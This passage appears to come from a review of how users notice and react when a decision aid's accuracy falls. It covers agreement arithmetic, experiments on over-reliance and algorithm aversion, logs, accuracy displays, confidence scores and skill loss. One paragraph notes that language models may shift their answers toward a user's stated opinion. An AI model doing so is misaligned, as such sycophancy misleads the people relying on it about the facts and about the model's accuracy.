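Users who never learn the right answer can still notice whether the aid agrees with them. Jones and colleagues describe a study by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, because they trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them. This works as long as people are usually right themselves.

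Suppose a loan officer is right with probability a and the aid with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

If the aid's accuracy p changes, its rate of agreement with an officer of accuracy a changes by (2a − 1) times as much. An officer who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate aid in 74% of cases. If the aid's accuracy falls to 80%, she will agree with it in 68%, a drop of six points instead of ten. Each case gives her about a fifth of the evidence that a known outcome would. But she gets this evidence immediately, and for refused applicants as well as approved ones.

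For an officer who is right 60% of the time, the same fall changes agreement by only two points, and for one who is right 50% of the time, it changes nothing. Jones's students answered 49% of the questions correctly in the first two experiments, and the researchers also arranged for the adviser to agree with each student on exactly half of the first four questions. Students therefore could not learn anything about the adviser's accuracy from how often they agreed with the adviser, which may help to explain why those without feedback learned so little.

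People can detect a fall in an aid's accuracy better by judging it only on the cases they feel sure about. If the officer is right in 95% of those cases, the fall she sees will be nine tenths of the actual fall, though she will have fewer cases to judge from. But on difficult questions, confidence is a poor guide to whether people are right. Jones's students were wrong 45% of the time when they said they were at least 90% confident.

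The formula also assumes that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, but after a change in the business both may make the same mistake. A controller's sense of what a month should cost comes from the same years of accounts as the aid's forecast. In the earlier example of a new production process, the aid forecast overhead of £68,000 when it was £86,000. If the controller would have guessed about £70,000, the forecast looks as sensible to her as it did before the change. Comparing the forecast with her own estimate may make covariate shift easier to spot, if she knows something about the new cases that the aid does not take into account.

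Agreement can also fall because the aid has improved. If analysts refit the forecast to the new costs and it rises to £86,000, a controller who still expects £70,000 may conclude that the analysts have broken it. An officer who is tired or new to the job will also disagree with a good aid more often, and may blame the aid.

Comparing an aid's recommendations with her own judgement helps an officer notice a loss of accuracy only if she forms that judgement independently. If she reads the recommendation before she looks at the application, she may adjust her opinion towards it without realising, and will then agree with the aid however inaccurate it becomes. Language models may also adjust their answers towards the user's opinion. Jones and colleagues list agreeableness among the features that could lead people to trust these systems regardless of accuracy. If a manager tells an assistant that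 a supplier looks sound and then asks for its opinion, its agreement is weak evidence that the supplier is sound or that the assistant is accurate.

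## What people do after an aid's accuracy falls

A user who suspects that an aid has become less accurate still has to decide whether to keep following it. The right choice depends on how good her own judgement is, so sometimes she should keep following the aid even after its accuracy has fallen.

### When to stop following an aid

Suppose a loan officer must either follow the aid on every application or ignore it completely. She should follow it as long as it is right more often than she is. If she is right 80% of the time and the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, she should keep following it, although it now makes almost twice as many errors. If it falls to 75%, she should stop. Following it then produces 25 errors in every 100 decisions, while her own judgement would produce 20, so she makes about 5 extra errors for every 100 decisions in which she keeps following it. At 50 decisions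 a month, stopping a year late adds about 30 errors.

The aid's fall from 90% to 75% accuracy adds 15 errors per 100 decisions. Ignoring the aid and going back to her own judgement removes only 5 of them, and somebody has to repair the aid to remove the other 10.

Stopping too soon is also expensive. If the aid is still 90% accurate, ignoring it costs 10 errors per 100 decisions, twice the cost of following it at 75%. If P is the probability that its accuracy has fallen to 75%, ignoring it is better when

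5 × P > 10 × (1 − P)

which means that P must be more than two thirds. A run of errors may leave her well short of that, as in the earlier credit example, where three in a row made a fall only 1.4% likely.

The user can also average a numerical forecast with her own estimate. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the errors' standard deviations. Suppose the errors in a controller's own estimates of overhead have a standard deviation of £50,000, and those in the aid's forecasts £40,000. She should give the forecast 61% of the weight. If the aid's figure rises to £60,000, she should reduce that to 41%. The aid is now less accurate than she is, but the error in the weighted average has a standard deviation of about £38,000, so she still does better with the aid than without it. If the forecasts have become consistently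 too low, she should add the usual shortfall to them before averaging.

### Choosing case by case

A loan officer can also follow the aid on some applications and overrule it on others. The table shows what happens to 100 applications if she is right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the aid's.

| | Aid 90% accurate | Aid 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 60 |
| Only the aid right | 18 | 15 |
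| Only the officer right | 8 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |

If she always knew whether she or the aid was right, she would make 98 correct decisions before the aid's accuracy fell and 95 afterwards. Suppose, more realistically, that she chooses correctly in 65% of the cases where her answer differs from the aid's. She would then make about 89 correct decisions before the fall, slightly fewer than if she always followed the aid, and about 83 after it, more than the 80 she would make alone. Choosing case by case is therefore more worthwhile after the aid's accuracy falls.

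Even 65% accuracy may be hard to achieve. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general-knowledge questions, saw advice and could then change their answers. Their first answers were right 62.7% of the time, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. They switched in 58.3% of the cases where the advice conflicted with their answer, but the switches introduced almost as many mistakes as they corrected, so their final accuracy was only 63.1%.

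Liu's reanalysis of the art and dermatology experiments suggests that experience doesn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In the art experiment, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 31% of the time, and people whose first answer was right switched to wrong advice 33% of the time. Among the dermatology participants, who had 15.5 years of experience on average, the figures were 10% and 15%. They were harder to persuade than the art participants, whether the advice was right or wrong. However, only five of the 24 recommendations each person saw were wrong. If those five concerned unusually difficult cases, the comparison understates how well people could tell good advice from bad.

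The art participants who best resisted wrong advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right. This suggests that many were sceptical of all the advice, which would reduce their errors after a fall in accuracy but increase them before it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found a similar imbalance among people who made their own judgement before seeing an AI's. They felt more confident when they correctly rejected its advice than when they correctly accepted it.

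Some aids display a confidence level with each recommendation. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that people follow advice more readily when the displayed confidence is high, and a simulation in *AI-supported clinical decision-making* suggests that this can make even a fairly weak aid useful. But the simulated aid's confidence was high when its advice was right and low when it was wrong. A real aid usually calculates its confidence from past cases. After concept drift, its confidence can stay as high as before in an ordinary month when its forecast is £18,000 too low, so a user who relies on the displayed confidence will follow the bad forecast.

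### Sudden falls

John Briggs's 2004 Virginia Tech dissertation, *An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment*, reports the overhead experiment described earlier and comes closest to the business problem. Briggs tested whether participants would rely on the aid before conditions changed and, to their detriment, afterwards. He also examined the feedback they received, when in the task they saw the recommendation, and how confident they were.

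People relied on the aid and were susceptible to over-relying on it. The feedback environment could improve reliance and reduce over-reliance, and the timing of the recommendation affected how far people followed it. The face-matching results suggest that timing may matter because people are more sceptical of advice that contradicts a view they have already formed. Briggs found no evidence that confidence in the task affected reliance. Confidence did seem to matter in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where a language model's wrong advice lost nearly all its influence only among students who were already very confident in their answer and had learned that the model was consistently wrong.

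In the chess experiment mentioned earlier, from *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), 100 people each made 30 chess decisions with advice from an AI. For each decision, they chose a move, saw the advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the accuracy of the advice fell suddenly, from 80% in the first 20 trials to 20% in the last ten. The other group had the less accurate advice first.

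Liu calculated how often the first group made good final moves:

| Trials | Accuracy of the advice | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

The moves people chose before seeing any advice changed little in quality relative to the other group's. The collapse therefore came from the advice, not from harder positions.

Someone who always followed the AI would have fallen from 80% to 20% accuracy, a loss of 60 percentage points. Participants lost about 49 points at first, roughly what they would have lost by following the AI in four fifths of trials both before and after the change, if their own ability stayed the same. By the last five trials the loss had shrunk to about 37 points, so they had probably begun to adjust, but slowly for such a large change. For anyone who learns the outcomes, each one provides almost 19 times as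 much evidence of a fall from 80% to 20% as of a fall from 90% to 80%.

Liu also analysed individual recovery among the 48 people who had made good final moves in at least 30% of trials 11–20. Only four of them (8.3%) got back to 90% of their own earlier performance in the last five trials. This figure may understate how well people adjusted, because their earlier performance had benefited from good advice. To reach 90% of the group's earlier average, a player would have needed good moves in about 63% of trials while most of the advice was wrong. Anyone who could not play that well alone would have fallen short even if they had ignored the AI.

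Business aids also rarely deteriorate like this. A credit aid that was wrong on four applications out of five would be very useful to an officer who did the opposite of what it recommended. An outdated aid is usually still right in most cases but wrong in a growing minority, so its users have less reason to abandon it. The ten trials after the fall were also too few to show whether people would have recovered fully with more time or settled at a level well below their own ability.

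### Gradual falls

Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) at Dalhousie University in Canada studied more gradual changes. They asked people to judge whether a picture contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid whose accuracy changed over 300 trials. For one group, its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points, and for another it rose from 50% to 100%. Participants rated their trust every ten trials but never learned the right answers.

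Trust fell in both groups. It lagged behind the aid's accuracy in the first group, and in the second it kept falling even after the aid had become perfect. The university's account of the experiment suggests that people who began with a bad aid soon stopped considering its advice, and so did not see it improve. Trust did rise in a later group whose aid improved from 70% to 100% accuracy, but the researchers recruited this group separately, so it may have differed from the others in other ways.

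Trust fell even in the second group, whose aid improved, so some of the decline in the group with the worsening aid may have come from tiredness or boredom.

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the experiment with a direct measure of reliance. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers excluded people whose unaided accuracy was below 56.7%, which left 80 of the 139 recruited.

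This time trust stayed flat in both groups, but reliance rose or fell with the aid's accuracy. With the worsening aid, the share of disagreements in which people switched fell by about 3 percentage points per block of 50 trials, or roughly 15 points over the session. With the improving aid, it rose by about 2 points per block. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, though neither trend was significant alone.

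Switching fell by only 15 points when the aid's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50%. An aid that is right half the time on a choice between two colours is no better than a coin toss, so participants should have stopped switching altogether. Holland and colleagues conclude that at low accuracy the aid's advice made people's final answers worse.

Reliance could also have fallen this much without anybody noticing that the aid had changed. Suppose a participant is sure of her answer for 50 pictures, where she is right 90% of the time, and unsure for another 50, where she is right half the time. When the aid disagrees with her, she switches in 20% of the cases she is sure about and 60% of the cases she is unsure about. A perfect aid disagrees with her only when she is wrong, which is in 5 sure cases and 25 unsure ones, and she switches in 53% of them. An aid that is right half the time disagrees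 with her in 25 cases of each kind, and she switches in 40% of them. Her measured reliance has fallen by 13 points although her rule is the same. The rule gives her some protection from the less accurate aid, because she mostly keeps the answers she is sure about.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, found little sign that feedback helped people adjust. They told 80 people the right answer after every trial of the same task, but trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy. People who started with the perfect aid trusted their aid more throughout the session than people who started with the 50% aid, even in the later blocks, when the first group's aid was less accurate.

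As the aid got worse, participants' performance fell more steeply than it rose in the group whose aid improved. A user who stopped following the aid in time would have performed no worse than she could alone, however bad the aid became. Holland and Neyedli therefore interpret the steep decline as a sign of complacency, in which people judge an aid to be good early on and then stop evaluating it. They inferred this from performance and did not measure reliance directly. This interpretation also seems at odds with Briggs's finding that feedback can reduce over-reliance, but the two tasks differ. A participant can't use one picture of coloured squares to judge the next, whereas a controller can use last month's overhead to improve her own estimate. Feedback could therefore both expose the aid's errors and give her a better alternative.

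### Whether reliance falls less than trust

Fike and colleagues conclude that when an aid makes errors, people's reliance on it may fall less than their trust. This would be worrying, because staff could complain about an aid and still follow it. Their conclusion rests mainly on the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues mentioned earlier, but they report that even trust fell only modestly in that experiment. Another study in their review found that describing a decision as risky reduced trust in an AI more than reliance on it, but participants in that study were not exposed to errors.

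In the Dalhousie experiment with direct measurement, by contrast, reliance changed and trust did not. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, the AI's advice became good again after a phase of errors. People's performance and reported reliance then returned to their earlier levels, but their trust did not recover. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that reliance falls less than trust.

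Trust and reliance are also measured in different units, which makes it hard to say which has fallen more. Suppose trust drops from 5 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people go from following the aid in 80% of disagreements to following it in 65%. Trust has fallen by 20% and reliance by 19%. As a share of each scale's full range, trust has fallen by 17% and reliance by 15%. But if people's trust ratings differ by 2 points on average and their reliance by 10 percentage points, trust has fallen by half the average difference between people, and reliance by one and a half times that difference.

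Even when reliance and trust really do change by different amounts, people need not be making a mistake. Suppose an officer is right 80% of the time on her own and cannot tell an aid's good advice from its bad. If the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, she should trust it less but follow it as much as before, because it is still more accurate than she is. If its accuracy then falls to 78%, she should trust it only slightly less but stop following it. Comparing reliance with trust therefore can't show that people rely on an aid too much.

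### Over-reaction to visible errors

Dietvorst and colleagues drew attention to the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in a 2015 paper subtitled "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". For example, a user might abandon an aid that is right 90% of the time after two bad recommendations and go back to their own judgment, which is right 80% of the time.

Later research also suggests that errors strongly affect trust. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* summarises evidence that failures reduce trust more than successes raise it. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined leaving a pet with a feeding robot during a 28-day trip. Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 10 over the first three weeks, then dropped to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned in the fourth. However, a feeding robot is not a decision aid. Its owner has a good reason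 to react strongly to one failure because the pet may go hungry, whereas a credit aid that makes one error in ten is working as expected.

People can react this way in their behaviour as well as their ratings. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which one group first received accurate advice and another received inaccurate advice, before both received advice of average quality. The first group reduced the weight they gave the advice by more than the second group increased it.

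The paper suggests that people's reactions may depend on what they have learned to expect. A single recommendation that is far off will surprise someone whose adviser has always been close to the truth. But a few good recommendations won't change the mind of someone whose adviser has been erratic, because she expects some of them to be good. By this reasoning, a strong reaction to one error may be sensible when a forecast has always been precise, but not when a yes/no aid has a known error rate, because each of its errors looks much like the last.

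The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues also provides evidence against a special aversion to machines. It compared advice from language models with advice from other participants. People relied less on a model that had been wrong more often, but did not distinguish in the same way between better and worse human advisers. Even a consistently helpful human persuaded them less often than a model that was right half the time. The human advisers may have argued badly, since they did not necessarily know much about the answers they had to argue for. Still, people who had seen a model make mistakes did not turn to other humans as a result.

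### Why people react too much in some studies and too little in others

People may react in much the same way to falls in accuracy of very different sizes, as Massey and Wu's theory of system neglect predicts. Suppose an officer who is right 80% of the time has always followed an aid that was 90% accurate. After seeing some errors, she follows it in only 60% of disagreements, chosen at random. If the aid's accuracy has fallen to 85%, she has over-reacted, and gets 83 decisions in 100 right when she could have had 85 by always following it. If it has fallen to 60%, she has under-reacted, and gets 68 right when she could have had 80 by ignoring it, a loss six times as large. A researcher studying the first case would report algorithm aversion and one studying the second would report over-reliance, although she did the same thing in both.

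People's reactions probably also depend on how obvious the errors are. The robot's owner could see that it had malfunctioned, whereas a bad overhead forecast looks like any other forecast. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones even before they had feedback, so some of the errors must have looked implausible. Over 21 cases, trust declined among participants who saw one series of cases but stayed fairly stable among those who saw another. Two departments could therefore react differently to the same fall in accuracy if the aid's mistakes were easier to recognise in one department's cases.

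Experience with the aid may also affect how people react to its errors. According to the pharmacist study, trust tends to stabilize as people use a system repeatedly. An error in the first week can then put someone off a good aid, while the same error after three years has little effect. The Dalhousie results fit this pattern, since participants' first impressions of the aid lasted for much of the session. If experience does have this effect, experiments with new users will tend to find over-reaction, and a business is more likely to see under-reaction among its long-serving staff.

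*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin showing that people with limited feedback on an AI's performance use rules of thumb that lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance. For example, a user might judge an aid by how often it agrees with her, which can mislead her in either direction.

Finally, average reliance can hide differences between people. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* sorts people into three types by how their trust changes with experience, and predicts a person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. Suppose five of a lender's ten officers stop using an aid after its first few errors, and the other five always follow it. Average reliance is 50%, which looks like a cautious response to a doubtful aid. But the officers who stopped are making avoidable mistakes if the aid is still good, as are those who still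 follow it if it has become worse than the officers.

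## Practices that help users keep track of accuracy

To tell whether they have abandoned a good aid or are still following a bad one, users need to know how often the aid has been right lately and how often they would have been right without it. They can collect both figures with fairly simple habits, and software can help. Most experiments on these practices used aids whose accuracy stayed the same, so they are better evidence of whether a practice changes how people use an aid than of whether it helps them notice a drop in accuracy.

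### Recording an estimate before seeing the aid's

A controller can write down her own estimate of overhead, say £480,000, before she opens the aid's forecast. The forecast then cannot influence her estimate, so a growing gap between the two is a warning sign. She also builds a record of her own accuracy, which she needs to decide when to stop following the aid.

Participants in *Adjust for Trust* answered science questions before seeing an AI's advice, and got 67% right. One version of the AI was right 71% of the time, and an overconfident version 64%. Someone with that 67% accuracy who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done better to follow the first version and ignore the second, but she would have needed to know her own accuracy to work that out.

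The main drawback is the extra time. If judging an application takes four minutes longer than checking a recommendation, an officer with 50 applications a month spends over three extra hours on them. She could judge only a random fifth of the applications this way, which would add 40 minutes. If she picked the cases herself, she might choose the easy ones and overestimate her accuracy.

Recording an estimate before seeing the advice does not by itself stop people from following bad advice. Participants in the chess experiment and in the second and third Dalhousie experiments all answered first, and many still switched to wrong answers after the aid got worse. Nobody in those experiments saw the advice before answering, so the results can't show whether people would have done even worse if they had.

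### Keeping a log

The user can turn these estimates into a log by adding the aid's recommendation, her final decision and, once it is known, the outcome. If the aid is a language model, she also has to reduce its several paragraphs of output to one line that can be scored later, such as "supplier will not fail within a year". Noting the type of case and any change of model version makes it easier to trace a run of errors to its cause.

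The most useful entries in the log are those where the officer and the aid disagreed. On yes/no questions, the more accurate of the two will be right in more than half of these cases, so the log shows the officer whether to follow the aid when they disagree. In the earlier example, where the officer was right 80% of the time, a 90% accurate aid disagreed with the officer on 26 of every 100 applications and was right in 18 of them (69%). A 75% accurate aid disagreed on 35 and was right in 15 (43%).

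At 50 applications a month, the worse aid produces about 35 disagreements in two months and has roughly an 80% chance of being wrong in most of them. For an aid that is still 90% accurate, that chance is only about 1%. These figures assume that she learns every outcome, but a lender learns outcomes late and only for the applicants it approves.

A log is a more reliable record of accuracy than memory. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to play a new attorney and judge, from five facts about each prospective juror, whether that person thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. Some participants could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. The equation was right for 77% of the survey respondents the researchers had fitted it to and 74% of the new people in the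 experiment.

Afterwards, participants estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. The average estimate was 49% among those who had learned the correct answers during the first part of the session and 61% among the others. Both groups had actually been right in only about a quarter of these cases.

In a second experiment, Sieck and Arkes asked some participants after every 40 decisions whether they had been right in at least half of their disagreements with the equation. In the next part of the session, these participants looked at its prediction in about 44% of cases, compared with 28% for the other participants. They also agreed with it slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance. The questions did not make them less confident in their own judgement, and the researchers suggest that they may simply have become more familiar with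 the equation.

Those participants answered from memory, and the equation's accuracy never changed. The experiment therefore supports using regular reviews to get people to consult a good aid. A written log could plausibly help users notice that an aid has got worse, but that claim rests on the arithmetic above.

### Displaying recent accuracy

Software can summarise the log for the user, for example as "right in 18 of the last 20 cases". The designer has to decide how many cases to include. The table shows the average reading after an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, for displays covering the last 20 cases and the last 200.

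| Outcomes since the fall | Last 20 cases | Last 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 85% | 89.5% |
| 20 | 80% | 89% |
| 50 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 80% | 85% |
| 200 | 80% | 80% |

The 20-case display responds quickly, but each error moves it by five percentage points. While the aid is still 90% accurate, the display shows 80% or lower about 13% of the time and 100% about 12% of the time. After the fall, it still shows 90% or higher about 21% of the time. A user who reacted to every reading would sometimes abandon the good aid or go back to the bad one. A cluster of errors also stays on the display for the next 20 cases, so low readings several days in a row may reflect the same errors.

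The 200-case display is typically within about two points of the true figure while accuracy is steady. But at 50 outcomes a month, it drops by only 2.5 points in the first month after the 10-point fall and takes four months to show the full change.

A better display would show both figures and the range that chance alone would produce. An aid that is 90% accurate gets at least 16 of 20 cases right about 96% of the time, so a reading of 14 deserves attention but 17 does not. A CUSUM would make better use of the same outcomes, but its running total is harder for most people to interpret. Neither display suits a controller who receives one forecast a month, because she would need 20 months to collect 20 cases. She would do better with a simple chart of how far each month's forecast was above or below the actual figure.

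The display takes little work to run once somebody is recording outcomes. It may not make people adjust to a changing aid, though, because people can know how accurate an aid is and still not use it well. Sieck and Arkes told participants that the equation had been right 77% of the time, but those in the first experiment looked at its predictions in only 30% to 43% of cases.

### Feedback on the user's own judgement

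The participants' main problem was overestimating themselves. They were right about 61% of the time without the equation and about 65% with it. They could have reached 70% by using just one of the five facts, the juror's opinion of sex before marriage.

Calibration feedback shows people how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In the second experiment, some participants saw a graph comparing the two and had to say whether they had been overconfident. The graph had no detectable effect on what they did next.

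The third experiment used an enhanced version with 75 students, who first judged 60 jurors without the equation. About half then saw the graph and had to enter, from memory, how confident they had been, how often they had been right, and how much and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. When the equation became available, these students looked at it in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the others. They agreed with it in 87% of cases, compared with 78%, and were right in 68%, compared with 64%. A finance department could run a similar exercise in about an hour, using old cases with known outcomes.

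This feedback was only about the students' own ability, so it could only change how willing they were to rely on themselves. Relying more on the equation improved their decisions because it was more accurate than they were. If its accuracy had fallen to 55%, the same feedback would probably have made their decisions worse.

Feedback therefore has to cover the aid's mistakes as well as the user's. Suppose a manager reviews only the cases in which an officer overruled the aid and was wrong. If the officer is right 80% of the time and overrules a 90% accurate aid whenever they disagree, the manager finds 18 such cases in 100 applications. When the aid's accuracy falls to 75%, he finds 15. He sees a slight improvement and still tells her to follow the aid more. His review leaves out the cases in which she overruled the aid and was right, which have risen from 8 to 20.

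Feedback only about the aid's mistakes can instead make people reject good advice along with bad, as many participants in the art experiment seem to have done.

Even accurate self-knowledge may not help people spot bad advice. Liu reanalysed an experiment by He and colleagues (2023) in which 249 people solved two batches of logic problems with an AI's advice, some of it wrong. Some participants took a tutorial between the batches. Among those who had misjudged their performance in the first batch, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. Part of this improvement may be due to chance, because people selected for a bad first estimate tend to make a better second one.

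The tutorial made no detectable difference to how often participants were right when the advice was wrong. The estimated change was a drop of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 8.9 points to a gain of 6.0, so a large benefit is unlikely. The jurors experiment may have had better results because its participants only had to follow a good equation more often. The people solving logic problems had to work out which recommendations were wrong, and knowing their own average performance doesn't help much with that.

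### Confidence scores

A confidence score with each recommendation might help people choose between good and bad advice, but scores are often too high or too low. *Learning to Trust*, published in March 2026, reports that people can learn to correct for this. Two hundred people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI said was more common and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. After each of the 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged correctly. The two colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

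The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores meant different things in different groups. With the overconfident AI, for example, the best rule was to believe it only when its confidence was above 75%.

| Confidence scores | Judgements correct, first 10 trials | Judgements correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
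| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who saw scores that were consistently too high or too low did as well by the end as those who saw standard scores. Reversed scores were much harder to use, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned how, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

This is encouraging for a supplier whose scores are badly scaled but stable. However, each person's scores kept the same meaning throughout, so nobody had to unlearn a pattern that had stopped working. Participants also received immediate feedback and had no way to judge the dots themselves.

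After concept drift, an aid still calculates its confidence scores from old cases, so the scores can stay high when its advice has become less accurate. Suppose an aid shows 90% confidence when it recommends lending to people who work at a large local factory, because nine in ten of them used to repay. The factory then starts to close, and only six in ten will repay, but the aid still shows 90%. Its recommendations about other applicants, which it labels 70%, are still right 70% of the time, so they are now more accurate than the ones it labels 90%.

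An officer who has learned to rely on the higher scores now trusts the aid most where it is least accurate. She is like the people with reversed scores, except that in her years of experience a score of 90% has meant the aid was right about 90% of the time, and she may wait a year to learn the outcomes.

A user can check an aid's confidence scores by sorting a log of its recommendations by score and counting how many were right. If 40 recommendations labelled 90% have known outcomes, about 36 should be right. If the score is accurate, 30 or fewer would be right in only about one in 200 such sets. The check takes a few minutes, but the user can find a problem this way only after the outcomes are known.

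### Warnings that conditions have changed

A message can warn users of a change before they see any outcomes. For example, it might tell a controller that the factory's new production line started on 3 March, that the analysts have not yet adjusted the aid for it, and that she should add about £6 per machine hour until they do. Without such a message, she has to infer the change from the aid's errors.

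Warnings work by raising the user's estimate of the probability that accuracy has fallen, before the user has seen any errors. In the earlier credit example, three errors in a row raised the probability of a fall to only 1.4%, because falls were so rare. Suppose the officer now hears that the lender has begun advertising in a new region, and that one in five such campaigns has reduced the aid's accuracy. The same three errors would then raise the probability of a fall from 20% to 67%.

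Frequent warnings are less useful. If only one warning in 50 precedes a fall in accuracy, three errors raise the probability of a fall to just 14%, and users who see many false alarms may stop reading the warnings. Somebody also has to know about the change and realise that it matters to the aid. Software can warn about unusual inputs automatically, but it will miss concept drift that affects ordinary cases.

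Evidence on such warnings is harder to interpret than the arithmetic. Sieck and Arkes warned everyone who could use the equation that it might do slightly worse on new jurors, so the warning's effect is unknown. Warning people about a specific change could plausibly help, but this argument for it assumes that they believe the warning and combine it sensibly with the errors they see. Massey and Wu's results suggest that people take too little account of how likely a change is, even when an experimenter tells them.

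### Interfaces that respond to the user's trust

An interface can also try to correct users when they seem too trusting or too sceptical. In *Adjust for Trust*, each participant answered 30 questions and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each. Doctors in the study, diagnosing invented patients, accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

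The researchers then had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when a participant's trust was below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They measured inappropriate reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of correct advice that they rejected, counting only cases where the person and the AI had disagreed.

Showing people supporting explanations when their trust was low reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. Showing them reasons for doubt when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well. A forced ten-second pause also helped people whose trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help those whose trust was low.

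The same approach worked with a real language model. When trust was very low or very high, people's final decisions were correct 67.8% of the time with the adaptive version and 58.4% without it. Each group was small, with 30 people, or 20 in the experiments with doctors.

None of the AIs became less accurate during a session, and the design could backfire with one that did. A user whose trust stayed at 9 after accuracy fell would see reasons for doubt, which would help her. But a user who noticed the fall and lowered her trust to 3 would see arguments for the bad advice, because the interface responds to how much she trusts the aid without information about whether she is right to. The researchers suggest that future versions compare trust with the AI's actual accuracy.

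There are also practical drawbacks. When the AI gave a supporting explanation, people had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and they had to rate their trust after every case. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but none of their methods could reliably identify when it was low or high.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a different kind of indicator, which tells users whether to trust their own opinion or the AI's in each case. Their software uses the details of the case and both opinions to estimate the best answer, then updates itself once the outcome is known. They tested it on data from three earlier experiments. Their published totals imply that following the best version of the indicator would have earned about 14% to 51% more reward than people actually earned with the AI's help.

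In one of these experiments, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel. The scores that Henrique and Santos report imply that the endoscopists were right in about 85% of cases with the AI's help, and that the AI alone was right in 87%. The best version of the indicator would have been right in about 96%, and another version in only 75%. A different version did best on each dataset, so a firm would have to find out which one suited its own cases.

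Nobody used the indicator to make live decisions, and it needs to receive each outcome immediately. The researchers also shuffled the cases before each run, which would have removed any gradual change in the original data. An indicator that keeps learning could in principle adapt to a fall in the aid's accuracy. But it is itself a decision aid, so somebody would have to monitor its accuracy too.

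### Skill loss and regular unaided cases

Most of these practices depend on the user being able to do the task without the aid. If she stops practising, she becomes a worse judge of its advice. When an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, her rate of agreement with it drops by six percentage points if her own accuracy is 80%, but by only three if her accuracy has fallen to 65%.

Skill loss also leaves an officer without a better option when the aid becomes less accurate. Suppose her own accuracy has slipped from 80% to 65%, and the aid's accuracy then falls to 75%. She should keep following the aid because it is still more accurate than she is, but she will make 25 errors in every 100 decisions. With her earlier skill, she could have stopped following it and made only 20.

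In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people lose a decision aid without warning. They had 291 people make 60 choices between a risky and a safe investment. Four fictitious experts gave opinions on each choice, and participants could learn from the results which experts to believe and when. For the first 30 choices, about half of the participants also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time.

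| Share of best choices | First 30 choices | Last 30 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Aid for the first half only | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had the aid | 60.2% | 65.1% |

After the aid was removed, people who had used it did worse than people who had never had it. The gap was five or six points over the first ten choices and about one point over the last five, so the former users seem to have caught up with practice. Over the whole session, they still made more good choices than the others, 66.8% against 62.7%. While they had the aid, they became less likely to overrule its wrong predictions.

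All the participants were new to the task, so the experiment shows that an aid can stop people from learning a skill, but not that experienced controllers would lose a skill they already had. The aid also disappeared completely, so its absence was obvious. Bauer and colleagues point out that the result still matters for concept drift, because a firm whose aid has become inaccurate needs people who can decide without it until there is enough new data to refit it.

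A firm could protect this ability by having staff decide some cases with the aid hidden. If an officer with 50 applications a month decides five of them alone, and is right 80% of the time when the aid is right 90%, the practice leads to about six extra errors a year. She can also use these 60 decisions a year to estimate her own accuracy, typically to within about five points, which is enough to detect a drop from 80% to 65% but not one from 80% to 77%. She could avoid the extra errors by looking at the aid's recommendation before making each decision final, but she might then try less hard, knowing that the aid would catch her mistakes.

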